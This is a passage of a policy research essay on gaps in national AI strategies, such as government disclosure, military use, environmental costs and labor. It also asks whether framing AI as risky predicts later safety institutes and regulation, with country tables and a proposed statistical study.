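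Some governments address in companion documents what their strategies omit. A Canadian directive requires federal departments to assess automated decision systems and publish information about them, and the Netherlands keeps a public register of government algorithms. In Colombia, a 2025 joint directive requires public bodies to disclose a system's purpose, data and developer. In the United States, the budget office memos that Koundouri and colleagues examined direct federal agencies to test high-impact systems before using them and to give people a way to seek redress.

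Only 18 percent of countries in the index (about 24 of 135) require any disclosure of government AI systems, the lowest figure for any policy it covers. Many more have transparency rules or guidelines for AI in general. The most likely explanation is that ministries find it easier to propose duties for companies than for themselves. The omission is serious where a strategy promotes AI for the police and no separate rule governs how the police may use it.

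### Military use

Only 15 of the 74 strategies have national security, law and order as a goal. Faveri and Bhasin note that governments often write separate defense strategies, and cite Canada's *Defence Industrial Strategy* of 2026, which discusses AI throughout. Their count also leaves out AI strategies written only for the armed forces, so the number is low partly because governments put defense policy in separate documents. The count also doesn't measure how many strategies warn about military AI, because the code covers any government that wants to ensure security, whether or not it sees any danger in military AI.

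Whether a companion document makes up for an omission in a national strategy depends on what the document contains. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021) notes that Australia's civilian AI ethics principles give no guidance for military use. Defense scientists had published a method for managing the ethical and legal risks of military AI, with practical tools, but Australia had not adopted a governance framework specifically for defense. Checking only whether a document existed would have missed this gap.

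Military AI is the omission with the best innocent explanation, since a separate defense document may cover it. A short reference in the strategy would be enough to direct readers to that document. If a government has no such document, or keeps it secret, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has set limits on autonomous weapons.

### Energy and the environment

Many governments present AI as a way to protect the environment. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The sustainability of AI beyond regulation*, almost none have considered how their strategies could reduce the environmental damage that AI itself causes. Mentioning the environmental risk that AI reduces but leaving out the risk it creates makes AI look more protective than it is.

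*Africa's AI Policy Ambitions Ignore Energy, Climate and Labor Concerns* (Obia, 2025) covers 14 African strategies and drafts, including the AU's. Six mention energy needs or alternative energy sources, and only three acknowledge that AI harms the environment. The AU warns that cooling data centers takes fresh water from regions already short of it. The Kenyan government mentions long-term effects on natural resources but does not say what it will do about them.

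A lack of domestic relevance can hardly explain why the African strategies leave out environmental harm. Obia notes that 85 percent of the world's people without electricity live in sub-Saharan Africa, and that many governments there want more data centers. According to Adams and colleagues, Kenya had to stop one large data center partnership because the facility would have needed nearly a third of the country's generating capacity. Foreign donors may have influenced what the strategies cover, since the German and British governments, among others, helped with several of them. But the same gap appears outside Africa. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which covers American federal documents from 2020 to January 2026, found that they rarely mentioned environmental harm and seldom discussed it in any detail.

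Leaving out environmental effects is easier to excuse in a strategy from 2019, when few people expected data centers to grow so fast. General energy and environmental law may also apply. But only 27 percent of the countries in the global index have an AI framework that covers environmental effects, and six of those 36 frameworks are binding.

Governments have begun to fill this gap more clearly than most others:

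- **Spain** has put concrete environmental obligations into its AI strategy.
- **Brazil** made sustainability a basic premise of its AI plan and has efficiency requirements for data centers.
- **Zimbabwe** requires environmental impact assessments before large AI deployments, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Green AI Governance in Africa*.
- **Senegal** promotes AI that needs few resources and wants to cover its effects in the country's environmental code.

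The progress may be partly because the problem is easy to see. A minister does not need a theory of AI risk to understand a choice between supplying a data center and supplying a city.

### Jobs and the people behind AI

Governments from China to Canada mention job losses, and Faveri and Bhasin found the subject often enough to give it a code, but governments tend to leave out any remedy other than training. In the global index, 72 countries have a framework on reskilling but only 39 have one on labor protections, such as limits on how employers may use AI to monitor staff. Few governments address workers' right to bargain over how employers introduce AI.

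The second number is also less impressive than it looks, because Adams and colleagues accepted EU law as evidence of labor protection for all 21 EU members in their sample. That leaves only about 18 of the 39 countries. Ordinary labor law may protect workers there, and a government could reasonably prefer amending it to adding a chapter to its AI strategy. Brazil's labor ministry, for example, has set up a working group on AI and employment.

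The people who label data and check the output of AI systems get even less attention. Obia found that only Kenya's strategy mentions their poor position. The Kenyan government writes that many citizens who work in AI are stuck in "bottom-of-pyramid" jobs and names Sama, a company at the center of disputes over working conditions, but the solution it proposes is better career progression. Ghana and Rwanda encourage data labeling as a source of work without mentioning exploitation. Their governments might argue that a badly paid job is better than none, which is a reason to attract the work, but a strategy could mention the conditions without losing any jobs.

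### When growth and safety conflict

Some strategies cover growth and safety at length but never discuss what happens when the two conflict. Ulnicane noticed the same omission in policy writing from before 2020. It has persisted partly because of the argument that safety wins trust, which implies that a government never needs to choose between growth and safety.

The argument is often correct. A hospital will stop buying diagnostic software that makes dangerous mistakes, so the developer has a commercial reason to prevent them. The argument fails when the harm falls on someone other than the customer. A model that helps a company's programmers find weaknesses in software may help criminals just as much, and making it safer could delay its release or make it less useful. Mengesha and colleagues warn that in such cases, commercial pressure to keep up with rivals tends to defeat voluntary restraint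 unless the state can verify and enforce developers' promises.

When a strategy doesn't say which aim has priority, readers find out only after the government decides. Faveri and Bhasin note that a mix of policies can be contradictory or counterproductive, and a government is more likely to miss a contradiction it has never written down. There is still some truth in the argument that strategies are compromises between ministries, and that budgets and laws are the place to settle priorities. The EU, for example, settled one conflict by law in 2026, when it delayed its rules on high-risk AI.

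The British government has been more open about its priorities. It wrote in its 2025 action plan that doing too little was riskier than doing too much, so readers can at least infer that safety would probably come second if it conflicted with growth. Its October 2026 warning to developers put safety before growth in the case that matters most, but that was an announcement, not part of a national AI strategy.

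## Whether framing goes with later institutions and regulation

Many people who read national AI strategies assume that a government that writes more about the dangers of AI will later do more about them. A testable version is that, of two otherwise similar countries, the one whose first strategy gives a larger share of its text to statements that AI creates a risk is more likely to later set up a safety institute or put binding duties on AI companies. The hypothesis uses a share because a long document can contain many warnings and still be mostly about growth. It uses the first strategy because a later one may describe institutions that already exist.

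No published study appears to test directly whether the framing in AI strategies goes with later institutions and regulation. Zhumadilov comes closest, in a study of 86 countries, but he tries to explain why governments frame AI as they do, using income, region, type of regime and AI capacity, and does not examine what they did next. In his preliminary results, frames about sovereignty and foreign dependence are concentrated in lower-income and middle-power states. A link between framing and later institutions could therefore partly reflect a country's wealth, which may affect both what its government writes and what it can afford to do. Araujo and colleagues described the first safety institutes but left it to others to explain why they emerged.

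### What counts as an outcome

Membership of the international network does not prove that a country has a safety institute. Kenya is a member, but Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found no evaluation body there. Their paper, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, covers rules on general-purpose AI in 19 countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier developer by their definition. Eleven of the twenty had an evaluation body by the end of July 2026, and of these only the EU's AI Office could act on what it found. The institutes' powers therefore vary too little to be much use in a comparison.

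Budgets vary more but are easy to misread. Araujo and colleagues report that the British institute's £100 million runs until 2030, while the American institute's $10 million covers a single year, so a fair comparison needs annual amounts.

The main distinction in regulation is between binding and voluntary rules. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) adds that a statute can lack penalties, as Japan's AI law does, and that voluntary guidance can be more detailed than a law. For example, Singapore's government has published frameworks for generative AI and AI agents that give companies detailed guidance but carry no penalties for ignoring it.

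Even the distinction between binding and voluntary rules can mislead if researchers record only legal form, because companies may treat legally voluntary guidance as compulsory. An interviewee told Schwab and colleagues that Japanese companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its license.

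### Why counting laws misleads

The number of AI laws in Stanford's AI Index is the easiest measure of regulation to find, but it is a poor measure of strictness. Whittaker's *AI Policy* reports that the United States passed 25 between 2016 and 2025, the most of any G20 country, followed by South Korea with 17. Yet the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and its federal policy has recently moved toward deregulation. If we used these counts, the hypothesis would fail badly, because the United States would rank as the strictest regulator even though its first strategy did not contain the word "risk".

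Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) counts laws found through an automated search of legislative websites for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". People and software then check the results. Each law counts once, whether it contains one sentence about AI or a hundred articles. The count excludes rules issued by regulators, which is why China's total is only one.

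A law about AI may restrict the government instead of companies. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 protects people's right to own and use computing power for lawful AI work "without undue government restriction", according to Stanford HAI. In a count of state AI laws, it would add one to the total, just as a law requiring safety tests would.

Comparing the index with its earlier editions is also risky. The previous edition covered 116 geographic areas and searched only for "artificial intelligence", according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2024* (2025). The new one covers the G20 and uses more search terms. A country's total could therefore change between editions even if its parliament passed no new laws.

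Schwab and colleagues counted individual provisions, which are a better unit. They found 382 relevant to general-purpose AI, of which 85 were in binding law. The United Kingdom had 44, second in the sample to Australia's 45. Only 12 of the British provisions were binding, and none of those put a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. South Korea had only 16, but they include binding duties on developers to assess and test very large models. Brazil, which rarely features in discussions of strict AI regulation, had 18 binding provisions, in criminal, judicial and electoral rules.

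### The countries side by side

The hypothesis is about how much of a strategy concerns harm from AI, but nobody has measured that share by one method in all the countries discussed so far. The table therefore uses a cruder test, in which a government "warned" if its strategy named a specific harm from AI and planned at least one measure against it.

| Country or bloc | Framing of the first strategy | Warned? | Safety institute | AI regulation in late 2026 |
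|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | AI reduces risks, falling behind, some harms | Yes | None; a coalition since February 2025 | Binding rules for particular services |
| United States | Falling behind | No | November 2023 | No general federal law; state laws |
| United Kingdom | Growth, with a warning about AGI | Yes | November 2023 | Existing regulators; narrow binding rules |
| Canada | Research, no dangers | No | November 2024 | No general law; a bill lapsed in 2025 |
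| European Union | AI creates risks, distrust slows adoption | Yes | AI Office, 2024 | General law with fines |
| France | Inequality, foreign dependence | Yes | January 2025 | EU law |
| Germany | Falling behind | No (doubtful) | Decided in June 2026 | EU law |
| Japan | Falling behind | No (doubtful) | February 2024 | General law without fines |
| South Korea | Falling behind, some harms | Yes | November 2024 | General law with fines |
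| India | AI as a remedy, with pages on harm | Yes | Announced in January 2025 | Guidelines; binding labeling rules |
| Kenya | Development, with harms from foreign AI | Yes | None | Bill in committee |
| Nigeria | Development, distrust slows adoption | Yes | None | Bill pending |

For the EU, the table uses the 2020 white paper, which was more a step toward a law than a strategy. For Nigeria, it uses the 2024 draft. For France and Japan, it uses the first full strategies rather than the brief ones of 2017. It omits South Africa because the government withdrew its draft.

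Germany and Japan are hard to classify because their strategies addressed harm, through worker consultation in Germany and research on biased systems in Japan, but gave it little weight. South Korea is also hard to classify because its government planned a joint response to deepfakes, which meets the test, but its strategy was among the most openly economic.

### A two-by-two count

Outside Africa, the table has ten entries, and nine of them have an institute.

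| | Institute | No institute |
|---|---|---|
| Warned (6) | 5 | 1 |
| Did not warn (4) | 4 | 0 |

The governments that warned look slightly less likely to have an institute, but only because China is counted as not having one. If China's coalition counted as an institute, every entry would have one and the difference would disappear.

Better coding would not fix this comparison, because only one of the ten places lacks an institute. The strongest possible support for the hypothesis would have been if that place had been among the four that did not warn. Even if framing made no difference, chance would produce that result four times in ten, and researchers usually want a result that chance would produce less than one time in twenty.

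The obvious solution is to add countries without an institute. Iluobe and Selvan rated how prominent safety is in the strategies of twelve African countries besides South Africa. They rated it high or medium-high in six and low in the other six. Schwab and colleagues found no evaluation body in Kenya or Nigeria. The next table is based on the assumption that the other ten have none either.

| Countries with an institute | Warned | Did not warn |
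|---|---|---|
| Ten entries outside Africa | 5 of 6 | 4 of 4 |
| Twelve African countries | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| All 22 | 5 of 12 (42%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

The enlarged table has plenty of countries on both sides, and framing still makes almost no difference. But the table is less informative than it looks, because nearly all the variation is between the two groups, which differ in income, in the age of their strategies and in how researchers coded them. No country in the African group has an institute, so framing cannot have any visible effect there. Several of these governments also published their strategies too recently to have had much time to follow them up.

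The most useful comparison countries would be wealthy ones that have no institute. Schwab and colleagues' sample includes four, Chile, Israel, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. Someone could code their early AI plans and compare them with those of Australia, Singapore and Switzerland, which do have evaluation bodies. Seven cases would be too few for a firm conclusion, but comparing them would teach us more about framing than adding another dozen poor countries.

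The comparison of laws counts the EU once and excludes France and Germany, which again leaves ten entries. Two of them, the EU and South Korea, have a general AI law with fines. Both are among the seven that warned, as the hypothesis predicts. However, if the two laws were assigned at random among the ten entries, both would be in the group of seven 47 percent of the time. And if a second coder decided that South Korea's strategy did not warn, the result would reverse, with one law among six that warned and one among four that did not.

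### Income and AI companies

Income probably explains part of why some countries have an institute and others don't. A government needs specialists whom AI companies also want to hire, and poorer countries have fewer of them. But income cannot be the whole explanation, because Israel and the United Arab Emirates could easily pay for a small institute, and India, with a much lower income per person, announced one on a small budget.

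Wealth and power explain laws much less well. Schwab and colleagues scored each of their twenty jurisdictions on its economy, defense, computing, diplomacy, democratic institutions and part in international AI governance. Japan came third but had no binding provisions on general-purpose AI. Brazil came twelfth but had more such provisions than any other jurisdiction except the EU. Peru came second from last but has a binding criminal law that covers AI.

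A country does not need a domestic frontier company to set up an institute. Eleven of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have a public testing body but no frontier developer. They count the United Kingdom among the eleven even though Google DeepMind is based in London, presumably because DeepMind's parent company is American. Having frontier companies to watch might also be a reason to set up an institute, which fits the United States, but China has such companies and no public testing body.

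Domestic companies may matter more for regulation, since governments have reasons to protect them. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have all drafted bills that would make developers test their models, assess systemic risks and report incidents. Several countries with stronger AI industries prefer voluntary methods. Schwab and colleagues suggest that countries with weaker AI industries may propose more ambitious regulation, but leave the question open. None of the four bills has passed, and strict duties are easier to propose than to enforce. South Korea also doesn't fit the pattern well, since it has both a large technology industry and a binding law.

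### ChatGPT and public attention

All the institutes in the table were founded after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) describes a similar shift in regulation, with governments relying mostly on non-binding measures, including the national AI strategies themselves, until the spread of generative AI changed the discussion.

ChatGPT reached nearly every country at about the same time, so its release can explain when governments acted but not why only some of them did. Framing might still matter if governments that had already written about danger responded faster, a pattern that fits Britain but not Canada.

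One exploratory analysis tried to measure what comes before AI regulation by combining a large database of news articles, Google search data and a hand-coded list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. Regulatory events rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT's release to 1.00 a month afterward. If the list covers all eleven years, that means about 14 events before the release and 37 after, which is a small sample for statistical tests.

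The analysis found that the amount of news coverage did not help predict regulation after accounting for search interest. That suggests public attention may matter more than the number of articles, but tests of whether attention predicts regulation were inconclusive. Attention, coverage, laws and AI capabilities may all have been rising together. The clearest statistical result was that search interest predicted more positive coverage later (p = 0.006, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so strong a link), while positive coverage did not predict search interest (p = 0.905).

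New capabilities alone did not seem to be enough to prompt regulation. The analysis found no regulation that directly followed the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition or AlphaGo's 2016 victory over a champion Go player. Few members of the public could use either system. How quickly regulators responded also depended on existing laws. Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT after about four months because it could use existing data protection law, whereas the EU needed years to complete the AI Act. The exact delays are much less certain. The typical delay in China is about 10 or 31 months, depending on how the analysis groups the technical milestones.

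News coverage of AI was most positive in the period when regulation sped up most. If that holds up, it weakens an assumption behind the hypothesis, since governments may regulate a technology because it has become important, whether or not they have come to fear it more. But the analysis measured framing in news articles, not in government strategies.

### Summits, blocs and elections

Summit diplomacy explains the pattern of institutes better than anything else in the table. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) lists Japan, France, Germany, Italy, Singapore, South Korea, Australia, Canada and the EU as having pledged institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024, though Japan had already set one up. Their early strategies had little in common, as the table shows for most of them. Germany took two years to act on its pledge, which suggests that its own concern about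 risk was not the main motive, though coalition politics and budgets can also cause delays.

Brazil, Chile, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates all signed the Bletchley declaration at the 2023 summit, but none of them has an evaluation body. The governments that later set one up were mostly close partners of Britain and the United States. Allies may have copied one another, or governments already worried about AI may have been keener to join.

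Similar institutions don't prove copying either. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), which compares governments' public lists of their own AI systems, notes that policies can spread through learning, competition, coercion or shared norms. But similar policies can also appear because officials face the same administrative problem. There is better evidence of influence for the first safety institutes. Araujo and colleagues trace the American and Japanese institutes to the British process that led to the Bletchley summit.

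Bloc membership matters mostly for laws, but the EU's AI Act also affects countries outside the EU. Experts consulted by Schwab and colleagues attributed Switzerland's lack of its own AI rules partly to reliance on the Act, which covers Swiss companies that sell in the EU. Classifying Switzerland as a country that freely chose not to regulate AI would therefore be misleading.

After an election, a country's institutions and regulation may no longer follow from its earlier AI strategy. In the United States, one election changed both the framing and the rules within months. In Chile, the government sent a comprehensive AI bill to the legislature in 2024, but the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported the bill's progress. Chile's strategy still reflects the views of the people who wrote it, but they are no longer in charge.

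### When regulation shapes the text

Regulation may also influence how a strategy frames risk, as it did with the European Commission's white paper. Sometimes the law comes before the strategy. Malta updated its strategy to match the requirements of the AI Act, according to Stanford HAI, and Japan's AI law obliges the government to write a basic plan. A researcher who used these later documents would find that strategies about risk go with regulation, but would be wrong to assume that the strategies came first.

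Using only each country's first strategy removes the clearest cases where the decision to regulate came before the strategy, but some remain. South Korea's 2019 strategy announced basic legislation for the AI era, so officials had presumably discussed a law before they published the strategy. A gap of several years between a strategy and a law is therefore weak evidence that the strategy came before the decision to legislate.

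### Predicting, causing and recording

People who say that framing matters may mean any of three things. The weakest is that **framing predicts** policy, meaning that someone who has read a country's strategy can forecast its later policy better than someone who knows only its income, allies and industry. The forecast can be useful even if the strategy has no influence on policy. For example, the white paper helped a reader foresee the AI Act, whether or not it helped cause the Act.

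A stronger claim is that framing causes policy, meaning that a government would have acted differently if its strategy had said something else. The British warning of 2021 is the most plausible example, because it gave officials work to do on AI safety. The warning probably helped if civil servants later cited that work when they proposed an institute, but probably not if they were responding only to ChatGPT and the prime minister's interest in hosting a summit.

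A strategy's framing may also reflect a choice already made. Ministers decide whether to regulate, and officials then write a strategy to match. The strategy would then predict policy very well, but rewriting it would not change the policy. A correlation alone therefore cannot show whether a strategy influenced a decision or only described it, and a better coding scheme would not fix this.

If strategies only record decisions that have already been made, campaigners who spend a year getting a paragraph about loss of control into one are wasting much of their effort. They would do better to talk to the ministers who make those decisions.

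### A study that could tell them apart

A good study would start with the 68 countries that had a strategy by the end of 2022, a year before the first institutes were set up. Coders who did not know what each government did later would read each country's first strategy in its original language and measure how much of the text presents AI as creating a risk. They would also record the proposed remedies, since a warning followed by a call for more research should predict a different policy than one followed by a call for a new law.

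The researchers could then estimate how quickly countries set up institutes:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βF + γX)

Here h(t) is the rate at which countries that do not yet have an institute set one up at time t. F is the percentage of a country's first strategy that is about AI-created risk, and X is other factors such as income. The baseline rate, h₀(t), is the same for all countries at a given time, so it accounts for worldwide shocks such as the release of ChatGPT. If β is zero, framing does not help predict the rate once X is accounted for. If β is 0.14, five more percentage points of text about risk would double the rate, because exp(0.14 × 5) is about 2.

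There are only twelve institutes, counting Schwab and colleagues' eleven and the American center. A common rule of thumb calls for about ten events per factor in such a model, so the data could support framing or income but hardly both. This limit will remain for some years, even if the coding improves.

Researchers can get more data from laws by counting provisions instead of whole acts. Schwab and colleagues also recorded 205 confirmed absences, where they searched for a type of rule and found none, so later researchers can distinguish a missing rule from a gap in the search. Casper and colleagues offer another possible measure, a list of 15 policies that would help governments find and study AI risks.

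American states would provide more cases, all under one federal government. *Investigating the Politics and Content of US State Artificial Intelligence Legislation* traces AI legislation in all 50 states since 2018, and Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* examines what encourages or constrains the AI bills introduced between January 2023 and October 2025. Researchers would need another source, such as governors' speeches, in place of national strategies. They would also have to separate bills that passed from those that legislators introduced mainly to attract attention.

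To find out whether a strategy's wording itself has an effect, researchers need differences in wording that do not come from the government's own plans. Borrowed language may provide some, since many African governments seem to have used the African Union's strategy as a template, and some probably copied its warnings without much thought. If copied warnings are followed by as much action as original ones, the wording itself probably matters, perhaps because officials and campaigners can cite it later. If action follows only the original warnings, they more likely reflect what the government already wanted.

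Revised strategies are less helpful than one might expect. Japan's government replaced its AI plan in July 2026 under the same prime minister as the previous plan, so an election cannot explain the new warnings. But more capable AI models had appeared in between, and they may have prompted both the warnings and the review of the AI law.

Researchers should also look at what governments did before they wrote their strategies. If the governments that warned about AI already had stricter privacy and consumer laws, their warnings may reflect an old habit of regulating. Drafts, cabinet papers and interviews with the people who wrote the strategies could help establish when ministers decided to act. If ministers decided before the first draft was written, the strategy could not have caused their decision.
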